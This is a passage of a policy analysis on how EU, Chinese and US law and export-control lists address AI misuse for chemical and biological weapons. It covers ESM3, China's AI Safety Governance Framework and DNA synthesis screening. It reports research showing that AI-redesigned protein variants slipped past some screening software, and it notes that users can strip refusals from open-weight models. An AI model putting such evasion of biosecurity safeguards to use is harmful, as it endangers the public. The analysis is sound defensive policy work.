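Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and many biological models may not qualify. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a family of models built by the company EvolutionaryScale to design and analyse proteins, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. Such models can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, but might also help someone design a biological weapon. Anyone can download the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The two larger versions are available only through the company's service, which has safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not appear to meaningfully regulate ESM3.

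Under the Act, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not specify whether many tasks within one science are enough. Recital 98 suggests they could be, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as sufficiently general. Recital 99 suggests they may not be, since its examples involve text, audio, images and video.

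Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, ESM3 is unlikely to qualify as a general-purpose AI model. The indicative test covers models that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission included language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. ESM3 produces protein sequences and structures, which are not language in this sense. However, the guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment.

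Qureshi and colleagues argue that even the smallest ESM3 model passes the computing part of the test, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations. That figure seems to belong to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. Training operations are commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (small units of data). For the smallest model, with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens reported in the paper, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21. The downloadable version therefore probably fails both parts of the test, which makes the gap wider than Qureshi and colleagues suggest.

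The legislators seem to have had biological models in mind. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists criteria for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, and it gives "biological sequences" as an example of a relevant input or output. But the Commission can apply these criteria only to a model that already counts as general-purpose. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The protein model ESM3 might not qualify, since some of its licences allow commercial use, but a university's model could.

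How much this gap matters depends on how dangerous the models are, and the evidence on that is thin. Qureshi and colleagues judged from ESM3's documentation, without running experiments, that the model could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. This evidence is a good reason to make developers assess the risk of such models, but it is not enough to justify banning them.

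The Code covers part of the problem indirectly. If a large language model can operate a biological model as a tool, the language model's provider should account for that in its risk assessment, but the biological model's developer has no such duty.

The Commission could reduce the gap without new legislation. It could revise its guidelines to include models that perform many tasks within one field, or it could interpret the Act broadly and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues want it to do both. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate a biological model directly would be a more robust solution, but it would take much longer.

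Another proposal would add biological models to the EU's export control list. This would do little about ESM3, because its smallest version is already public and its developer, EvolutionaryScale, is American. The listing would have more effect on a European developer that had not yet published its model, although it still would not restrict users inside the EU.

### The proposed Biotech Act

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a European Biotech Act, mainly to make the EU's health biotechnology industry more competitive. Biosecurity is also among its aims, according to the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*. The Commission was concerned that national rules on screening potentially dangerous biotechnology products were inconsistent or missing.

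The proposal would control sensitive technologies and synthetic sequences listed in an annex. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society groups, welcomed this approach. It recommended licensing the end users who may receive products of concern, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

These controls could stop someone from obtaining the physical materials needed to make what a model has designed, but they would not require the model's developer to test the model or restrict access to it. The European Commission describes the AI Act as the uniform framework for AI models, which suggests the Commission did not intend the Biotech Act to regulate them separately. Qureshi and colleagues treat risk assessments for biological models as something legislators could still add.

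The proposal was at an early stage in mid-2026. In June, health ministers agreed a position on an accompanying directive about modified micro-organisms and organ processing. They held only a first debate on the regulation containing the biosecurity rules (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*). The Council and the European Parliament still had to agree on a final text. A second Biotech Act is due to follow (Council of the EU, *An integral EU Biotech Act II for a competitive Europe*, 2026), so legislators may have another chance to deal with biological models.

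### Who enforces the rules

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office starts with technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

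Member states license exports, set the penalties for breaking the export rules and prosecute people who make chemical or biological weapons. In 2024 they reported 487 refusals of dual-use exports and 270 infringements, so the export controls are in active use, but these figures do not show whether any of the cases involved AI.

A dangerous model could therefore concern several authorities. The AI Office might learn from a company's report that its model is unusually good at helping with chemical weapons while a national licensing office is deciding whether the company may export it. The Code has no procedure for passing such a report to the licensing office. Its deadlines for reporting incidents apply only after serious harm or a serious security breach, so the Code would not require a company that blocked a user planning a chemical attack to alert the AI Office immediately.

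## How do Chinese AI misuse provisions use existing weapons law?

China's misuse provisions use more terms from weapons law than the American and European ones do. The main one is the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. Its first version puts weapons risks under "dual-use items and technologies", a standard term in Chinese export licensing, and advises companies to follow export control rules when they supply models abroad. But it mentions no weapons treaty and does not define a chemical or biological weapon. The main binding rules for Chinese AI companies mostly concern political and social content and have no category for weapons. China's export control and biosecurity laws could apply to some of the help a chatbot gives, and on paper they go further than the US and EU rules.

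### The first version of the Framework

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists AI risks and matches them with countermeasures. The standards committee TC260 issued it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. One listed risk is that AI could greatly reduce the abilities non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

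TC260 recommends that developers select training data strictly to exclude sensitive data on these weapons. It also recommends that companies limit their services to what users need, remove features that people might abuse and get better at tracing the end use of their systems. The Framework proposes requiring registration for AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, but gives no figure.

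Tracing end use is a familiar idea in export control. A company that hosts a chatbot can monitor conversations, but it has no obvious way to follow an answer once the user has copied it. TC260 does not explain how tracing would work in that case.

The Framework's only instruction on export control is for companies that provide AI models and algorithms abroad to comply with "export control requirements". This sentence appears among the measures on data, next to one about cross-border data flows. A table at the end of the document matches each risk with its countermeasures. For the misuse of dual-use items, it lists only the limits on services and the tracing of end use, leaving out both the export control instruction and the exclusion of weapons data from training. TC260 therefore seems to have treated export control as a general compliance matter for companies with foreign customers, not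 as a safeguard against weapons.

The sentence may not refer mainly to weapons controls. China has a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely, and in 2020 the government added personalised recommendation algorithms to it while the United States was pressing for a sale of TikTok. A Chinese AI company could easily read "export control requirements" as a reference to that catalogue.

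### Version 2.0 on training data and retrieval

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre released in September 2025, describes the weapons risk as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

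The new version explains that developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include foundational knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model searches outside documents and uses what it finds in its answer. Extremists or terrorists could use the model's knowledge and its retrieval ability to learn how to make such weapons. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the passage at length, including its claim that this would end up "undermining existing control regimes". The passage does not specify whether these regimes are the treaties, the supplier regimes or China's own controls.

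Version 2.0 repeats the advice to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. This helps with open-weight models because users can often remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests, but adding detailed knowledge that the model never learned is harder. However, excluding the data does not address retrieval, the other half of the problem version 2.0 describes. A model can still read a document that was not in its training data if a user supplies it or a search tool finds it.

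Deciding what to exclude from training data is also hard. A weapons design is obviously sensitive, but much of the foundational knowledge is ordinary chemistry, biology and physics, which a useful model needs. Neither version's advice on training data refers to China's export control list, which identifies particular technologies that the government already considers sensitive. The list could have helped developers filter out unpublished material on those technologies while keeping the textbooks.

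Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. It acknowledges that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposes stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from these models, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. The response is weak for a country whose leading developers publish so many of their models, because nobody can trace the end use of a model that runs on someone else's computer. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the weekly industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026).

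Another addition is a scale of five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. None of these factors measures whether a model can help with a weapon. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, requires companies to define capability tiers specifically for CBRN risks.

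Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the attention to extreme risks, including weapons of mass destruction, one of the most important changes in version 2.0. That attention may matter more than the countermeasures. The Framework is only guidance, and its official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a "technical document". But Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025.

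Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that it updates the risk categories and countermeasures but keeps the basic approach. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a long appendix on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its preface highlights automated cyberattacks, dangers that spread from computer networks to the physical world, and self-improving models, but does not mention weapons of mass destruction.

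### Borrowed law or shared vocabulary?

The Framework lists missiles where Western AI documents list radiological weapons. China's State Council Information Office uses the same four categories, in the same order, when it describes the country's export controls as covering "nuclear, biological, chemical, missile and other dual-use items". Until December 2024, China also had separate export rules for each category. These parallels, along with the references to dual-use items and end use, suggest that the Framework's drafters took their list of weapons from export control, or at least from officials familiar with its terms.

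The rest of the sentence in version 1.0 probably comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, whose definition of a dual-use foundation model the NIST draft also used. That definition covered serious risks to security, economic security or public health. Its first two examples were a model that makes it easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons and one that enables cyberattacks on a wide range of targets by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The sentence in version 1.0 names the same three kinds of security, then gives the same two examples in the same order and with the same four verbs. TC260 seems to have adapted the American definition and replaced CBRN with the categories that Chinese officials normally use.

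This weakens the case that the Framework borrows from export control law. Even the term "dual-use" could have come from the executive order, although "dual-use items and technologies" is much closer to the wording of Chinese licensing rules. The reference to missiles could also reflect Resolution 1540, which covers "means of delivery" as well as weapons. All of these texts share a vocabulary, so the four categories can't prove that the drafters worked from a particular statute.

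The evidence suggests that the Framework borrows only the names of categories from existing law, not their legal definitions, so developers still have to decide what counts as a biological weapon or as sensitive data. The Framework also includes one sentence reminding companies of export rules they already had to follow.

The choice of categories could still affect what developers test. A Chinese company that followed the Framework literally would have no specific reason to check whether its model helps with radiological weapons, while an American or European company that tested only for CBRN risks might not check whether its model helps with missiles.

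### The bans on weapons and on assistance

The Framework could have used definitions already in Chinese law. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, defines biological weapons in almost the same words as Article I of the BWC, so the general purpose criterion is part of Chinese domestic law.

The Biosecurity Law also bans instigating, funding or assisting others "in any way" to develop, make or acquire biological weapons. This is broader than the assistance clauses in the BWC and section 175 of the US criminal code, which do not cover help to individuals. The ban does not exclude advice a company gives through software. However, the law relies largely on the Criminal Law for punishment, so a company that did not know what a user was planning would be unlikely to face prosecution.

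Another provision of the Biosecurity Law could be more useful for regulating AI. It requires government departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technologies that people could use for bioterrorism or biological weapons, and to supervise the listed items. These lists apply inside China as well as to exports. In principle, the government could list a type of biological design model as a "technology" and supervise who develops or uses it. Governments can't use US and EU export lists to supervise domestic users in this way. General-purpose chatbots would be harder to list because so little of what they do involves pathogens.

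The main implementing rules for chemical weapons are the 1995 Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals. They regulate who may produce, use and trade four categories of chemicals, the first three of which broadly correspond to the CWC's schedules. Only government-designated companies may import or export chemicals in those three categories or the technology for producing them. A chatbot that gave a foreign user unpublished production technology might therefore breach these rules too. But the rules cover only listed chemicals, so they would not apply to an unlisted chemical that somebody meant to use as a weapon.

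The Criminal Law deals with these weapons mainly through general offences on terrorism and on dangerous substances, including pathogens and toxic or radioactive materials. It therefore covers the radiological threats that the Framework leaves out. It also punishes people who teach criminal methods or knowingly provide technical support for others' online crimes. Like the US offences, these depend on what the accused knew or intended.

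Another offence depends less on what the provider knows about the user. An internet service provider can commit a crime if it neglects its legal security duties, refuses to correct the problem after regulators order it to, and serious consequences follow. Regulators can therefore put pressure on an AI company before anyone proves that it knew about a specific plot. The company must have neglected an existing legal duty, however, so it matters which duties the AI rules impose.

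### Could Chinese export controls reach a model?

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020 and covers goods, technologies and services, along with related technical documents and data. Its definition of dual-use items includes those with both civilian and military uses, especially those that could be used to design, develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery. Model weights could plausibly count as technology or data under this definition, and a detailed answer about a controlled production process almost certainly could.

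Suppose a Chinese company hosts a chatbot, and a user in Indonesia asks it how to produce an item on China's control list. If the answer contains controlled technology, the company has probably exported it and needed a licence. China's export control law also applies when a Chinese company provides a controlled item to a foreign person, so the company could also need a licence to give that answer to a foreign student in Shanghai. This resembles the American rule on deemed exports.

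Access to the model itself is a harder case, as it was for the US government in its dispute with Anthropic. But China's Ministry of Commerce would have an easier argument than its American counterpart because the Chinese law also covers services. The ministry could call access to a chatbot a service without showing that the model's weights had been transferred.

Even so, the company would need a licence for that service only if the government had placed it under export control or if the catch-all applied. China's unified dual-use list has around 700 entries, and none appears to cover general-purpose AI models. The Ministry of Commerce has so far shown more interest in AI that foreign buyers might develop with Chinese goods than in exports of AI itself. In October 2025 it announced case-by-case reviews of rare earth exports meant for AI research with potential military uses, then suspended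 the measure the following month.

China's catch-all applies if the exporter knows, should know or has heard from the authorities that an unlisted item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. It also applies if the export may endanger China's "national security and interests". This ground is much broader than the Australia Group's catch-all, and officials could use it against a model for reasons unrelated to weapons. A separate power lets the government impose temporary controls on unlisted goods, technologies and services for up to two years. The government must announce these controls, so other developers would at least know which models it was worried about, unlike when the US government wrote privately to Anthropic.

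China's Export Control Law, as written, seems stricter on open-weight models than the US rules because it has no general exemption for published information. However, some lists and notices have exempted technology in the public domain, and the government has little desire to stop Chinese companies from publishing models. At a press conference in July 2026, a spokesman for China's economic planning agency cited more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models worldwide as a sign of progress. The government would probably restrict a model's release only if it had strong evidence of danger or another strategic reason to keep the model in China.

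### The rules that bind AI companies

China's main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They prohibit content that promotes terrorism, extremism or violence, incites people to overthrow the state, or breaks other laws. They do not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Instructions for making such weapons could fall under several of the general prohibitions, but the Interim Measures do not require companies to test for this risk.

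The Chinese provisions require a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities to act against the user, keep records and inform the authorities. A company in China that caught a user planning a chemical attack would have to report it, whereas the EU's code of practice would not require an immediate report to the AI Office. The Chinese duty begins only when the company discovers the activity, so its usefulness depends on how well the company monitors conversations.

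The Interim Measures cover services that a company offers to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop models without offering them to that public, so a model available only to foreign customers is not covered. Export controls could apply to supplying those customers, but only if the technology is controlled or there is a known risk. A developer that only publishes its weights could avoid most of the duties in both sets of rules.

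*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, fills in the details. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but it supports the filing process that public chatbots must go through, so companies have good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business helped draft it.

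The standard lists 31 risks for training data and answers, none of which is about weapons. The list includes terrorism, extremism, violence, threats to national security, intellectual property breaches and several kinds of discrimination. A company needs at least 2,000 questions to test its model's answers, including at least 50 on each of the 17 risks that concern political values or discrimination and at least 20 on each of the others. It could meet these minimums without asking any questions about chemical or biological weapons.

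The pass mark is also unsuitable for weapons risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks, which may be reasonable for offensive language, since each instance does limited harm. But a model could easily pass and still give a determined user dangerous help with weapons, because such help would make up a tiny share of its answers.

The rule on refusals requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and to answer all others, presumably to stop chatbots from avoiding every sensitive subject. But a model that followed the rule literally would have to answer ordinary-looking technical questions from people who want help with a weapon. The US and EU approaches, which start from what a model can do, are better suited to this problem.

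The rules on training data are more demanding but allow for some error. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy" information, and it must filter all data before training. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, 96% must pass. The Framework's advice to exclude all sensitive weapons data is much stricter but voluntary.

This pattern fits Sheehan and Singer's observation that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. Most of the newer rules deal with other subjects. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls in general terms for monitoring AI risks and strengthening supervision. Interim rules on AI services that imitate human interaction came into force in July, as 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心 reported.

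Two projects could eventually bring weapons into the binding rules. In July 2026 the government's standards agency began work on a mandatory national standard that will set basic safety requirements for AI agents. The economic planning agency also promised to speed up work on a general AI law. Either could require testing for weapons risks, and a general law could take its definition of a biological weapon from the Biosecurity Law.

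### AI in the arms control white paper

The State Council Information Office published its arms control white paper in November 2025, two months after version 2.0 of the Framework. The chapter on chemical weapons says that security concerns about dual-use chemicals, combined with technologies such as AI, are an increasingly prominent problem. It also mentions an international workshop on AI and chemical safety and security that China hosted with the OPCW. The white paper thus connects AI directly with the CWC, unlike version 1.0 of the Framework.

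The white paper's biosecurity chapter warns that new biotechnologies face greater risks of misuse and refers to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for scientists, but it never mentions AI. The nonproliferation chapter notes that scientific and technological progress has complicated the risk of non-state actors acquiring weapons of mass destruction, but it doesn't mention AI either. The white paper discusses AI separately, in relation to military uses, and calls for human control over weapons.

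Despite the omission, the Chinese government does see a connection between AI and biological weapons, since version 2.0 of the Framework had just described one. Chinese academics also openly discuss AI misuse more broadly. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, examines how terrorists and criminal groups could misuse advanced AI and what governments could do about it, domestically and jointly. The collection followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation.

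A more likely explanation is that different parts of the government handle the two subjects. The white paper names ministries and other bodies that work together to implement the BWC, including those for foreign affairs, defence, science, public security, agriculture and health. It does not name the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees the AI Framework, although that body could be among the "other institutions" that also take part.

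## What do control lists add to AI safeguards, and where do they fail?

Control lists can supply the names of particular pathogens, toxins, chemicals and machines, which US, EU and Chinese misuse provisions mostly leave out. Some AI developers already use lists to decide what to remove from training data, and some DNA suppliers use them to decide which orders to check. But lists work poorly against designs that nobody has seen before, and they cover little of the general laboratory advice that a chatbot can give. The United States, the EU and China also have no shared list for biological items, although they share lists for chemical and nuclear ones.

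### From a list to a safeguard

A list of controlled pathogens is a reasonable starting point for testing a model for biological risks, because governments have already agreed on it and outsiders can check whether the tests covered every entry. The same list can help a filter flag conversations that need closer attention, and help a DNA supplier decide which orders to hold until it has checked the customer.

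The filter is the hardest of these to build from a list. Doctors, vaccine researchers and students often ask about listed pathogens, so a model that refused every question naming one would block their legitimate questions. It would also miss dangerous questions that don't name the pathogen. A listed name works better as one signal among several, including the kind of help the user wants.

DNA suppliers have the most experience with lists. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has its members compare orders with a database drawn from the US select agent list, the Australia Group's list and other national lists. The select agent list covers pathogens and toxins that US laboratories may hold only if they register with the government. The 2024 US screening framework also relied on the select agent list, and added the Commerce Control List for orders from abroad. From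 October 2026, the framework was also to cover sequences known to make an organism harmful, even if the organism is on no list. President Trump ordered a revision of the framework before that date.

EvolutionaryScale used the select agent list to filter the training data for the downloadable version of its protein model ESM3, removing proteins from listed agents. It also removed sequences found only in viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, instead left out all viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. That avoids depending on a list, but it removes more data that medical researchers could use.

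In public test sets, export control law has mainly affected what developers leave out. WMDP, a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions, measures knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its developers removed export-controlled information before publishing it. Other tests are organised around skills instead of listed items. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes tests of whether AI agents can complete key parts of dual-use laboratory work, and reports that they increasingly can, both in computer-based design and in experiments. These skills apply to many organisms, so a list of pathogens would be a poor way to organise such tests.

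Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 3.2 models (2024) prohibits uses that involve materials or activities covered by the US munitions rules or by the federal statutes that implement the BWC and the CWC. Citing these laws gives users a more precise rule than a general ban on weapons. But the rule is only a licence term, and Meta can't see what people do with weights they have downloaded.

### One control from agreement to law

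Nucleic acid synthesizers make DNA or RNA from a digital sequence, and assemblers join the pieces. BIS worried that software for these machines could let people produce pathogens and toxins without first obtaining controlled genetic material. In November 2020 it proposed controlling the software and invited public comments. The Australia Group adopted a control in May 2021 through a "silence procedure", under which a decision stands unless a participant objects by a set date.

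BIS published its final rule in the Federal Register (2021) on 5 October, five months after the Australia Group's meeting. The new entry, 2D352, covers software that is designed for listed synthesizers and assemblers and is "capable of" designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. BIS also controlled the technology for developing this software. Exports to the group's other members generally need no licence, but exports to China do.

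The EU took longer to add a matching entry, which the European Commission's *2022 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2023) announced in January 2023, 20 months after the group's agreement. Oppenhoff (2023), a German law firm, called the software entry the most substantial change in the update's biological and chemical part, but expected the update as a whole to have little practical impact.

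Such delays vary in length. The European Commission's *2022 Exceptional Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2023) adopted the group's 2022 decisions by February 2023. In the United States, a December 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) implemented decisions from both 2023 and 2024, so some took a year or more to take effect there. That is a long delay for AI, where developers release several generations of models in a year.

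China's dual-use control list appears to have no equivalent. Its entry for biological processing equipment, 2B352, has the same number as the American one but includes neither synthesizers nor assemblers. The software entries in the same category cover other industrial equipment, such as machine tools. This is probably because China built the list from older rules. CISTEC (2025), a Japanese research centre on export controls, found that the unified list of December 2024 mostly reorganised items China already controlled. The list's numbering largely follows the EU's, with some gaps. China could still stop a particular export under its catch-all, but a Chinese exporter who checks only the list would find no reason to apply for a licence.

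In the American debate over the software, one commenter objected to the words "capable of" because an exporter may not know everything a product can do. BIS replied that a control limited to software designed specifically to make pathogens and toxins would be far too narrow, and it chose a test based on capability. AI developers face the same choice, since a model's dangerous abilities are rarely what it was built for. The US definition of a dual-use foundation model later used a capability test too.

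But the entry also requires the software to be designed for the listed machines. This keeps the control manageable and excludes most AI models. A general chatbot is not designed for a synthesizer, and neither is a protein model that only proposes sequences. A program that combined such a model with software that operates a listed machine might be covered.

Another commenter argued that the 2018 export control act allows emerging technology controls only on "technology" in the narrow sense of know-how, not on software. BIS answered that the act's term "technologies" also includes software and physical goods. This reading would have helped the government in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, because a model could be an emerging technology without counting as know-how, but it would not have settled the dispute over process.

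### The laboratory instruments of January 2025

In January 2025 BIS tightened its controls on two kinds of laboratory instrument without the Australia Group's agreement. Its rule, *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology To Address Dual Use Concerns About Biotechnology* (2025), covers advanced flow cytometers, which measure many characteristics of individual cells, and certain mass spectrometers for studying whole proteins. Both were already on the Commerce Control List, but their old entry required a licence for exports to only a few countries, such as North Korea. The rule exempts medical devices that US regulators have authorised.

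BIS was mainly concerned that these instruments produce large, high-quality biological datasets, which other countries could use to train AI systems and biological design tools. The military uses it had in mind were human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new materials and "possibly biological weapons". It imposed the stricter controls for reasons of national security and regional stability, not under its chemical and biological weapons controls. Exports to many allied countries need no licence, while applications to export to China face a presumption of denial. BIS expected about 1,170 additional licences a year.

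Governments jointly agreed on the 2021 software control, which addressed a recognised route to a biological weapon. The instrument rule is mostly about military competition and secondarily about weapons proliferation. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), issued eight months after the instrument rule, includes the synthesizer software but neither instrument.

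BIS had a practical reason to act alone. The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons, so it was not the obvious place to discuss brain-machine interfaces. The Wassenaar Arrangement was a more natural forum, but it works by consensus and Russia is a member. However, a commenter on the 2021 rule had warned that controls by one country are less effective and put American companies at a disadvantage. If a manufacturer elsewhere can supply a comparable instrument, the rule mostly shifts the sale to that manufacturer. The rule also does nothing about biological data that are already public, which developers can use without buying any instrument.

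### Designs that are on no list

In an experiment published in 2022, a drug discovery company tested whether its AI system could propose toxic chemicals instead of avoiding them. A Swiss government initiative on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats had asked the company to look into misuse. According to *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a Future of Life Institute policy paper (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), the system produced thousands of new candidates, most of which were not on any government watch list.

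Chaudhry and Klein overstate the results by describing them as thousands of novel chemical weapons. The system predicted that the molecules would be toxic, but nobody made them, and the prediction does not show that they would work as weapons or that anyone could produce them. Still, a supplier who checks orders only against a list would have no reason to stop an order for a new toxic molecule.

The general purpose criterion narrows the legal gap that lists leave, because it also covers unlisted chemicals. Some lists also cover more than the substances they name. The CWC's Schedule 1, for example, covers whole families of chemicals defined by their structure, including many compounds that nobody has made. The remaining gap is therefore mainly in prevention, because suppliers need something to check before shipping, while prosecutors can rely on purpose after an arrest.

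Biology has a similar problem with redesigned proteins. Screening software has traditionally compared ordered sequences with known dangerous ones. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team, reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce variants of proteins of concern that some screening software missed. They generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins on a computer and tested four screening tools on them. They did not make any of the proteins, so they could only predict which variants would still work.

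The team shared the problem with the software's developers before publication, and several updated their tools. The updated tools caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their function. This large improvement did not require any government to amend a list. But the tools missed the rest, and newer design tools may produce variants that are harder to recognise. The fix also helps only where suppliers screen their orders.

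In China's control list, a note to entry 1C351 extends the entry to human and animal pathogens that are newly found in China or whose biological characteristics have clearly changed, if they could do serious harm. That wording might cover a pathogen someone had altered with an AI model's help, although it does not extend to new toxins. But software cannot compare an order with a pathogen that nobody has described, so an exporter would have to judge the risk and could easily get it wrong.

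Governments can also be slow to list things they already know about. CWC members first added chemicals to the treaty's schedules in 2019, a year after an attack in England with a type of nerve agent publicly known since the 1990s. AI makes this delay a more serious problem because it can generate new candidate chemicals far faster than governments can meet to list them.

### Advice is harder to list than equipment

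Only one of the eleven equipment entries on the Australia Group's biological equipment list includes software. The group controls software only where an entry mentions it, so most biological design software is uncontrolled unless a catch-all control applies.

The group's rules on "technology" cover advice because they include technical assistance such as instruction and consulting. The technology must be directly associated with a listed pathogen, toxin or piece of equipment. Public information and basic research are exempt, and governments apply the rule only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". China's list similarly controls technology for developing, producing or using listed pathogens, and it counts guidance, training and consulting as technical support. Its notes also exempt technology and software in the public domain.

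These rules could cover an unpublished procedure for producing a listed pathogen. They are unlikely to cover a chatbot that helps a user plan an experiment or work out why it failed, because the same help would be just as useful with a harmless microbe. That may be the most valuable help a model can give a novice. A developer that tested only for knowledge of listed items could therefore conclude that its model was safe even though it was very good at teaching laboratory work.

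AI might make control lists easier to apply to text. Smith and colleagues report that companies, research institutes and universities are considering AI tools to classify products under export control rules, partly because transfers of controlled software and technology are increasing. A developer could use a similar tool to compare a model's draft answers with the list entries. The tool would identify listed items more reliably than it would determine whether a procedure was already public, so people would still have to review the difficult cases.

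Many existing safeguards apply only once somebody tries to obtain physical materials. The *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a short hackathon paper, mapped 18 American and British policies that might apply to AI protein design tools and found that most take effect after the model has produced its output. The study is small, but its finding is consistent with how control lists work. There is a good case for acting at that stage, since a design cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, but it means the lists give developers very little guidance on what their models should refuse to do.

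### How far the lists overlap

| | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals in the CWC schedules | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| Other chemical precursors | Follows the Australia Group | Follows the Australia Group | Own list of eleven |
| Pathogens and toxins | Follows the Australia Group | Follows the Australia Group | Own list |
| Software for gene synthesis machines | Controlled since October 2021 | Controlled since January 2023 | No matching entry found |
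| Nuclear dual-use items | Follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Participates in the Nuclear Suppliers Group |

The overlap is strongest for chemical weapons. The United States, the EU and China all work from the CWC schedules, and China's list includes the families of chemicals that the treaty's members added in 2019. China's list also repeats the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon, including the purpose criterion. Evaluators in all three could therefore use the same schedules to choose topics for testing AI models on chemical weapons, without negotiating a new list. They would need to keep the detailed questions confidential and add questions about unlisted chemicals.

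For nuclear weapons, the shared lists cover specialised materials, equipment and related technology. A developer could use them to test whether its model advises people on obtaining controlled equipment. They are much less useful for testing knowledge of weapons design, much of which is secret.

China is not a member of the Australia Group, and their biological control lists have no common source, but the lists overlap considerably. China's list names 19 of the first 23 viruses, in alphabetical order, on the group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026). China also lists some pathogens that the group does not, such as the dengue virus. A joint test could start with the pathogens on both lists, which would leave out relatively few of the obvious ones.

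The equipment lists differ more. China does not list the synthesizers that the Australia Group controls, but it is stricter on some other items. It lists certain small fermenters and clean-room units, for which the group only recommends that governments raise awareness in industry.

China could close the remaining gaps without joining the group. It could unilaterally promise to follow the group's lists, as Albania and Montenegro recently did, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). It could also copy individual entries, such as the one on synthesizer software, into its own list. Either step would make it easier for DNA suppliers in the United States, the EU and China to use the same screening database, although Chinese suppliers can already choose to screen against the group's published list.

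## What have the treaty bodies done about AI?

The treaty bodies have mostly discussed AI rather than made decisions about it. The most detailed work is a year-long study by the OPCW's scientific advisers. BWC members have spent almost four years negotiating a package of reforms that includes a scientific advisory body, which could study AI. They had not adopted the package when their final negotiating session opened on 7 December 2026, and the published drafts would not legally require any government to regulate AI developers.

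### The BWC Working Group

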